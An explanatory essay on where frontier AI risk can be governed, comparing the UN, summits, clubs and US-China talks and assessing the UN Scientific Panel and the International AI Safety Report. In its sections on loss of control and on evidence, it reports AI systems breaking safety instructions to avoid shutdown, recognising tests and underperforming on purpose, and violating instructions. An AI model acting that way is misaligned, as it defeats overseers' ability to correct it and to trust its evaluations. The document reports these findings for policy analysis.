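# United Nations or summits and clubs: where frontier AI risk can be governed

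## What a venue must be able to do about frontier AI risk

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, analyse data and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems usually did one job. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier models. These models may affect people everywhere, and since 2023 governments have argued over which international rules should apply to them and which venue should make those rules. A venue is any standing body or recurring meeting where governments can agree on a measure, carry it out or enforce it.

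Many venues already deal with AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several that met within about six weeks of one another. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, hosted AI executives at a working lunch in Évian. The United Nations (UN) convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, grew to 24 signatories. These venues differ so much in membership and powers that a measure suited to one may be unworkable in another.

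### Frontier AI and its two main dangers

Frontier AI is improving so quickly that a rule naming a particular model or a fixed test score will soon be out of date. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023 and around 95% by spring 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, are also improving. The panel, a UN body of 40 experts, cites a finding that the length of the software tasks leading agents can finish has doubled every four to seven months.

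Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, mainly from people who misuse AI for a biological, chemical or cyber attack and from AI systems that escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

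Misuse becomes more dangerous as models give expert skills to people who lack them. The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. The United Nations Scientific Panel reported that preview models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but the Scientific Panel considers the actual extent of the danger poorly understood. Safeguards also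 depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises one can deliberately underperform, which weakens the main method for finding problems before release. By mid-2026 AI developers were reportedly generating 75% of their new code with AI, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder. It is still unclear how likely a loss-of-control catastrophe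 is. The laboratory cases show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether people would fail to contain it.

### Whose consent a measure needs

Developers train and run frontier models on thousands of specialised chips working together, so the locations of large computing clusters roughly show who could build such models. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used public data up to March 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. The shares are based on where the machines are located,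 and users elsewhere may rent them through the cloud.

Newer data point the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimated in October 2026 on its page *AI chips* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records. Chinese companies probably have access to somewhat more computing power than their recorded holdings suggest, because Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

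Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and Epoch AI points out that most of it probably does not go to the frontier developers. China has roughly a seventh of the computing power but produced about a third of the notable models in 2025. The United Nations panel reported that American institutions produced 59 that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13.

American consent is therefore indispensable to any measure that restrains the development of frontier models, and Chinese consent is very nearly so. A treaty signed by the other 191 UN members would reach about a tenth of the computing power in the sample. Controls on chips need a different set of governments. NVIDIA in the United States designs the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print them. The Scientific Panel lists all three steps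 among those in the supply chain where one company has 80% or more of the world market. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, but it could endorse the principles of Pax Silica in a separate statement, as Tanner and colleagues record.

Government consent may still not be enough. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release themselves. A state can legislate for the firms on its territory, but the American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Under that framework, an international scheme for testing American models before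 release would need the developers' agreement as well as the US government's.

### Seven jobs

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) divides AI governance into four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, the sharing of benefits, and collective security. These categories are too broad for catastrophic risk. Sharing benefits does not itself prevent an attack, though it may well determine who signs up to the measures that do. Standards and security each combine tasks that require quite different powers. Dividing the work more finely gives seven jobs.

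1. Shared evidence: giving governments a common account of what the models can do and how serious the dangers are.
2. Common texts: negotiating the definitions, principles and resolutions to which later rules can refer.
3. Voluntary commitments: getting companies or governments to promise conduct that no law yet demands. A typical promise attaches a safeguard to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability in a model at which the safeguard applies.
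4. Model testing: having specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before its release.
5. Incident warnings: telling other governments quickly when a model has caused serious harm, escaped its limits or fallen into the wrong hands.
6. Supply restrictions: keeping chips, chip-making machines or dangerous models from buyers who might misuse them.
7. Verification with enforcement: letting outsiders check whether a state or company has kept to an agreed limit, and imposing a cost if it has not.

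A single measure can require most of these. Suppose governments want to stop companies from releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. They need evidence that the danger is real, a text that defines it, a test that can detect the ability, and a way to find out whether a developer skipped the test. A venue that supplies only the text does useful work, but the text doesn't improve safety until someone supplies the rest.

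### Six tests and why they conflict

Six tests show whether a venue can do a given job. The most obvious is whether the holders of frontier AI capability take part. Another is whether everyone else sees the venue as legitimate, which matters because a model built in one country can help an attacker in a second country strike a third. Governments outside the small group of AI powers must also report incidents, police trade and pass laws for a measure to work on their territory, yet they have had little say so far. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. These governments may also want something different from a venue. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups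 ranked safety first.

A venue must be able to act quickly because AI can advance a long way during a slow procedure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a frequent model for proposals on AI, publishes its main assessments every six to seven years, as Klein and Patrick note. If agents kept improving at the rate that the Scientific Panel cites, the length of the tasks they can finish would double at least ten times between assessments. But governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A venue with good testers can ease this dilemma by gathering evidence sooner, but most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

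The last two tests are the ability to protect secrets and binding force. Testers may need access to a model's inner workings, which its developer will not hand over if they could leak, and news of an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers as much as defenders. The International Civil Aviation Organization protects sensitive information by publishing the results of its safety audits but sharing those of its security audits only with member states. It also has some binding force. Members can suspend the vote of a state that does not comply, and all of them are supposed to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. Klein and Patrick observe that the International Maritime Organization, by contrast, audits its members but has no mechanism for settling disputes and hardly any means of enforcement.

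These tests conflict with each other. The more a measure binds, the more reason a leading AI power has to stay away, since it has the most to give up and can do without the venue. Including more governments adds legitimacy but slows decisions, because each one wants time to read, object and amend. States concluded the convention of the International Maritime Organization in 1948, for example, and it took effect only ten years later. Secrecy also conflicts with legitimacy, because 193 governments probably can't keep a secret for long, but if only three know a test result, the other 190 have to take their word for it. And since many of the people with the technical skill work for the companies that build the models, a venue that borrows them lets those companies help write the evidence about their own models.

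The right balance between speed and wide support depends largely on how long the ability to build a dangerous model stays limited to a few developers. If it stays limited for years, a small group that includes those developers' governments can act quickly and seek wider support later. If it spreads within months, through published weights or cheaper training, a rule agreed among a few states will soon miss some of the developers who matter, and protection will also depend on the support of other states. Klein and Patrick foresee a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, because they do not expect any single body to cope with all this. They acknowledge that such an arrangement can leave gaps, duplicate work, and let states take each question to whichever forum suits them.

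### Kinds of venue and how they decide

A universal venue is open to every state, a club selects its members, and a bilateral venue has two members. Their decision rules matter as much as their membership. Under majority rule, a measure passes if enough members vote for it, even if the rest object. Under consensus, a measure passes if no member objects, which is a weaker requirement than every member actively approving it. A member with a veto can defeat a measure that the others support.

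| Kind of venue | Example | Usual decision rule | Who can block a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | UN General Assembly | Majority vote (two thirds on important questions), often after a search for consensus | No single state |
| Small council within a universal body | UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with a veto for the five permanent members | Any permanent member |
| Club | G7; Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls | Consensus | Any member |
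| Bilateral | Talks between the United States and China | Agreement of both | Either side |

The United States and China cast two of the General Assembly's 193 votes, but they hold about 90% of the computing power in the sample that Pilz and colleagues compiled. A majority can outvote them but cannot make them change how their companies build AI. Clubs decide by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto, so the founders' choice of members determines much of what a club can do. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier developers. But it would depend on the two governments with the strongest reasons to distrust each other, and no other country could outvote either of them.

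## Why China favours the United Nations and Western governments built summits and clubs

China wants states to agree on the rules for AI at the United Nations, with an equal say for each. Western governments take different positions. Britain started a series of small summits because it wanted technical answers quickly. The European Union wrote its own law and supports the UN's scientific work. The United States promoted UN texts on AI as late as 2024 but now rejects global governance of AI altogether. Each government has an argument for its position, and most also stand to gain from it.

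### China's case for the United Nations

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, and within a week China's Permanent Mission to the UN had sent it to the Secretary-General. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. Safety has been part of the Chinese position from the start, as the ministry also asks for a testing system based on levels of risk and for AI that always stays under human control.

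The phrase "main channel" comes from the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It appears in one of the plan's 13 points, on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. There it concerns the digital divide and a fair system of digital governance. In a separate point on safety, China asks for risk testing, shared information and an emergency response to AI threats, but names no venue for them. China Daily (2026), a state-owned newspaper, reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, went further in summer 2026 and called the UN the main channel for global governance of AI as a whole. China does not specify in these texts which UN body it would trust to test a model or pass on a warning.

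China gave its fullest reasoning in June 2026 in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (State Council Information Office, 2026), which puts sovereign equality first among five principles. It argues that rules will have wide recognition and a solid legal basis only if all countries take part in making them as equals. It condemns "small yards with high walls", meaning tight controls on selected technologies, and predicts that "exclusive governing clubs" will lose their foundation. It concedes that multilateral bodies often discuss a matter without deciding it, or decide without acting. It blames governments that neglect their obligations, particularly "a certain major power" that has left international organisations and cut their funding. It favours reforming the UN rather than replacing it.

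This is a good argument about legitimacy, but equal participation may make a rule acceptable without giving the UN skilled testers or access to an American laboratory. China also combines equal participation with decisions by consensus and, in the 2023 initiative, with full respect for differences between national policies. These conditions would let any government, including China's, decline a measure it disliked. China is therefore not offering to put Chinese developers under UN control when it favours the UN.

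### Three Western positions

Britain made the case for small technical meetings in 2023. Shortly before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own models and that only governments could properly assess the dangers to national security. He thought it was too early to write laws for a technology that nobody yet understood well. He wanted governments to build the capacity to test models first, and for that they needed the leading developers and all the leading AI powers, including China, to take part. A meeting of 28 countries and the EU could do this sooner than the UN, with its 193 members. The drawback was that the host chose the guests. Kenya and Nigeria attended, but most developing countries did not.

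The EU has less need of an international rule-maker because it already has rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" if they offer those models in Europe, wherever they are based. But a UN panel might produce an account of the dangers that governments outside Europe will accept, which European law cannot do. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Spain, an EU member, led the negotiations on the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue with Costa Rica. CSIS found that Western states generally supported both bodies but wanted independent experts, chosen on merit, to run the process. Many developing countries put more weight on states' right to shape the panel.

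The United States has changed course the most. CSIS traces American support for international texts to the first Trump administration, which in 2019 endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Under President Biden, the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. In early 2025 the second Trump administration declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and that September it rejected all "centralized control and global governance" of AI. About a month later, the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were counterproductive.

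The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explains the reasoning. It complains that international bodies promote burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan does not deny that frontier models are dangerous, and it directs federal agencies to work with developers to test whether the models can help with cyber attacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The administration wants to do this testing at home and to control exports through a club. Allies should adopt American export controls, and the United States should use tariffs and its own export law, which applies abroad, against those that don't. The Atlantic Council, another Washington institute, observed that the plan treats partners largely as customers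 or as obstacles. In the British idea of a club, by contrast, governments compare technical findings.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told other governments in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that international schemes are either symbolic or take away a country's self-determination. He also said that focusing on speculative risks protects the leading companies and shuts developing countries out, and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue of keeping up a "general atmosphere of fear". He offered American technology instead, with public finance to help poorer countries buy it and volunteers to help them use it.

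Kratsios's argument for local rules is sensible for schools, hospitals or privacy, where countries reasonably want different things. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, which crosses borders, and he did not explain how local rules would deal with that. Another official, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cyber threats, infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to do so, Nextgov reported in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump was still vowing to oppose "globalist" regulation (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026).

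### What each side stands to gain

China's and the United States' arguments closely match their interests, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make the arguments wrong. Observers usually offer four explanations, for which the evidence is uneven: China wants developing countries' votes and relief from export controls, while the United States wants to guard its technical lead and distrusts Chinese influence in UN bodies.

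China courts developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, CSIS noted, China sided closely with them and warned against AI governance becoming a game for a club of wealthy nations. Iraq made the same point on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. China has also paid for a larger place in the organisation. Its share of the UN's regular budget rose from less than 1% in 2000 to over 20% in 2025, according to its State Council Information Office. But there is no evidence that this goodwill would win a vote on a particular safety measure. Support may also depend on how much China is prepared to spend, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the June white paper as a balancing act between global ambition and financial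 restraint.

The argument that export controls motivate China rests on the wording and timing of its statements. China objects to technology barriers in all three documents. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi announced the initiative the next day, as International Business Times reported. In November 2026 Xi called for "free and open trade" shortly after Washington had announced further restrictions on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026). The timing proves little, because the United States tightens these controls often and China must have drafted the initiative beforehand. The wording is better evidence, since a government interested only in safety would hardly need to mention supply chains every time.

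But this motive explains the complaint better than the choice of venue. The General Assembly cannot lift an American export control and can at most make it look less legitimate. China also does not object to such controls on principle. It restricted its own exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

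The US government openly states that it wants to preserve its lead in AI. Its action plan aims to turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The lead gives the United States a reason to resist limits, but it does not explain the change in policy, because the country was also ahead in 2023 and 2024, when it was promoting international texts. A more likely cause is that the current administration gives less weight to the danger and more to the cost of regulation. CSIS reports that Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that existential risk was an "ideological fixation".

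Distrust of China is also real, and it has some basis. CSIS found that China had expanded its presence in international standards bodies and invested heavily in their work, though with mixed results. But in its action plan, the administration makes the same complaints about the G7 and the OECD, which don't include China. A Tech Policy Press analysis concluded that regulation and cultural agendas seemed to annoy the administration more than Chinese influence did. Distrust also does little to explain why the United States was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue. In the plan, the administration recommends arguing for American views inside such bodies, and staying away made it easier for China to lead there.

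The American administration objects to regulation even in clubs of friendly countries, so distrust of China does not seem to be the main obstacle to winning its support. Moving a binding measure from the UN to the G7, which excludes China, would probably not be enough.

### Neither side keeps to its own venue

China attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after it had come out against exclusive groups, even though Britain had picked the guests. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office also praises the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, none of which is open to every state. China seems to object mainly to clubs that exclude it or work against it. It could still accept a technical meeting of limited size, provided it has a seat.

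China has also founded its own body outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Daily reported that Fu told diplomats WAICO would complement the UN by working on capacity-building, policy dialogue and technical cooperation, and that any country could join. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which gives WAICO the larger role of coordinating rules on how to classify the risks of large models. If WAICO took on that role, it would be hard to distinguish from a competitor of the UN. The institute contrasts WAICO with rule-making in the G7, but thinks China and the United States could still jointly govern the most dangerous AI, such as models that help to make biological weapons.

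Western governments also bring frontier risk to the UN. France has done so, and in September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a call to control frontier models. It asks for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards, and a study of whether to create an international institution (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported it at the launch. Much of this was on Britain's agenda in 2023. Britain now plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, to seek a single set of global principles and standards.

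The United States also deals directly with China, the rival whose influence it fears. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States also endorsed the wider declaration of the New Delhi summit, according to Brookings, even though Kratsios had used that summit to reject global governance.

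In practice, the United States rejects international bodies with authority over AI, but not every text or conversation about it. It might agree to share warnings or compare test methods, particularly in an arrangement with one other government. Under this administration, it almost certainly would not let an international body decide whether an American company may release a model.

### Developing countries and the fear of gatekeeping

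Most governments belong to neither camp, and many of them worry that safety rules will keep them from getting advanced AI at all. At a Security Council briefing in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to deliberately slow, or "pace", frontier AI development, but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" through which a few countries or companies control access. Jahangir and Hendrix collected similar concerns from other governments that week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo feared that the digital divide would turn into an AI divide. South Africa demanded an African stake in the rules and pointed to the minerals that Africa supplies.

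To see the mechanism Dar had in mind, suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain capability threshold without passing safety tests. The leading companies already have such models and the staff to run the tests. A Pakistani company that reached the threshold five years later would have to ask foreign experts for permission, and might have to disclose its methods to them. The rule would favour the early leaders even if governments had adopted it only for safety.

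A reasonable reply to the charge of gatekeeping is that a limit on frontier development binds the leaders first, because only they are at the frontier, and gives everyone else time to catch up. Whether such a limit turns into gatekeeping depends on who runs the tests, whether a newcomer who passes them gets the same rights as the leaders, and whether other countries can use existing models in the meantime. Export controls on chips are harder to defend against the charge because they restrict access by nationality or destination, and a restricted country cannot escape them simply by making its models safer.

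Developing countries disagree about AI rules. Türkiye wants a UN convention. India insists on each nation's right to build its own models and choose how to deploy them. Nigeria refused to surrender its "technological future to paranoia", a view similar to Kratsios's, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance. China's claim to speak for the developing world is therefore too simple, and so is the American claim that safety rules hurt developing countries. Kratsios and Dar both worry about entrenching the leaders in AI, but Kratsios concludes that there should be no global rules, whereas Dar wants a condition attached to them.

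That condition allows for a bargain. China Daily reported that at the UN briefing where Fu presented WAICO, a Zambian diplomat called computing power the binding constraint for most African countries, and Pakistan's ambassador asked for data, models and technical support as well as finished products. A government that wants these countries to support a restriction on frontier models could offer them computing time or a role in testing as part of the same deal. That would probably not persuade Argentina, which objects to the regulation itself.

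## Establishing shared evidence: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Scientific Panel already try to give governments a common account of what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the Report in 2023, and the UN set up the Panel in 2025. Both review existing research, and neither is supposed to recommend policy. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel. They differ mainly in who picks the experts and who has final say over the text.

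### How the UN chose 40 experts

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed over 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The final list has members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China.

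The UN General Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it alleged had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

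The United States was nearly alone in its vote, since its allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. But the result cannot make American officials read or accept the Panel's reports. The two American members don't help much either, because they represent only themselves.

### A remit with few instructions

Western and developing countries disagreed over how much influence states should have on the Panel, and this disagreement shaped its remit. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel's leaders to write its rules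 of procedure.

The member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) set its rules, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to disown the findings later. The AI panel skipped government approval and was much faster. It first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel, said at the United Nations launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Because no government has approved any of it, any government can ignore it with few consequences. The first full report is due in 2027.

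The Assembly also confined the Panel to non-military matters, which the Panel interprets as excluding military chemical and biological misuse. It can therefore study whether a model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. Governments that also worry about state programmes will need another source of evidence on them.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it less able to provide evidence, and he later mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to do enough. Bengio answered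 that the UN had given the policy question to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists could still campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do.

In practice the Panel comes close to giving advice. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and it assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale. Many governments would agree, but the United States disputes that assumption, so a sceptical American official could fairly say that the Panel has taken a side on where AI risk should be governed.

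### A report under one chair

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the Safety Report in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

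The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers decide what to do with it, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. Governments can therefore see the draft and dispute its findings, but they cannot block them. This probably produces a more coherent text than one negotiated by 40 people. It also concentrates a lot of trust in Bengio and one host government, Britain, whose AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

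The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that it would complement the UN panel.

### What they found about catastrophic risk

In its preliminary report, the United Nations panel warns that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they already violate them in some cases. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

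The lack of a guarantee means that nobody can show that these systems will stay under control, but the Panel does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. How much the finding matters to a government depends on where it places the burden of proof. Regulators expect a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe before they approve it, and under that standard the Panel's finding would be a strong reason to hold back a model. A government that wants proof of harm before it restricts anything would find it much less persuasive.

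Bengio and colleagues reached similar conclusions five months earlier. Like the Panel, they warned that models can recognise tests. They also reported that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, though most such measures were still voluntary. They wrote that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

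The Panel's report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, for example on the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. The Panel adds wider agreement, as its members include scientists from China, Russia, Iran and the United States. Ressa called its report "the floor of our concern", since the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The Panel's report is also more up to date, covering the cyber abilities of the preview models that developers tested in spring 2026, after the Safety Report came out.

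Some evidence suggests that this wider agreement helps in China. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the Panel for moving the debate from competing opinions towards evidence. It also calls for independent testing and incident reporting, arguing that companies' self-assessments are far from enough. This is one university's view and does not commit Chinese developers to anything.

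### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio has much less power over the Panel than over the Safety Report, since he co-chairs the Panel with Ressa and needs the other members' agreement. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two senior advisers to the Safety Report, also sit on the Panel.

The overlap between the two bodies gives governments consistent terms and lets each body know what the other is covering. But a mistake in one report can easily pass into the other, and a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to dismiss both. His years of public warnings about AI make that reaction more likely.

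Narrowing the Safety Report reduced the duplication but did not end it, because the Panel also emphasizes frontier risks. The overlap would be more useful if different people led the two reviews, because agreement between them would then be stronger evidence. A government can use the Safety Report for technical detail on frontier risks and the Panel's report to show that experts from many countries share the concern.

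### The dispute over independence

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, introduced the Panel at the launch as the first global, "fully independent" scientific body on AI. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. They object that outsiders cannot check its independence, but stress that they have no evidence of capture by industry or governments. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

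Money is one of their concerns. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of technology wealth. It does not publish the amounts, any conditions, or its members' declarations of interest. The declarations matter because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict.

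They also question the Panel's evidence and priorities. The Panel criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. For instance, it cites Anthropic's own announcement about an Anthropic model when discussing AI and software flaws. Tucker and colleagues find no explanation of why catastrophic risk gets more attention than the harm existing systems already do, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Ressa's account of the drafting partly answers this concern, because a few members could hardly have imposed their views on the rest if the contested claims needed the most negotiation. But she also described the report as the minimum on which all members agree, whereas the report itself claims only a broad consensus and expects no member to endorse every point, without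 showing who disagreed or about what.

The criticism is weaker on independence from governments. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC. The resolution does not provide for such filtering, and the Panel says it had full discretion over the content. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance. Criticism of the secretariat is fairer, because the UN office that coordinates it has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that governments had wanted to draw on the wider UN system instead of giving that office the job.

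In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assesses. These ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but they make it harder to justify keeping the amounts, conditions and declarations private. Britain had asked the Panel in February to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Doing so before the 2027 report would be an easy way to answer much of the criticism.

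### What neither body can see

More transparency would not give either body better access to the models. The Assembly asked the Panel to analyse existing research, and Bengio's team does the same for the Safety Report. Neither has the power to demand a company's test results or the right to examine an unreleased model. The Panel acknowledges that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal duties to disclose.

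Companies control access to some of the most important evidence. Bengio said at the United Nations launch that they use internal models, which nobody else can access, to write the code for their next models. The companies therefore hold the best evidence on whether this is speeding up AI progress. Outsiders face a similar problem when they test models for deception. Researchers can train a tool to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but they can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual.

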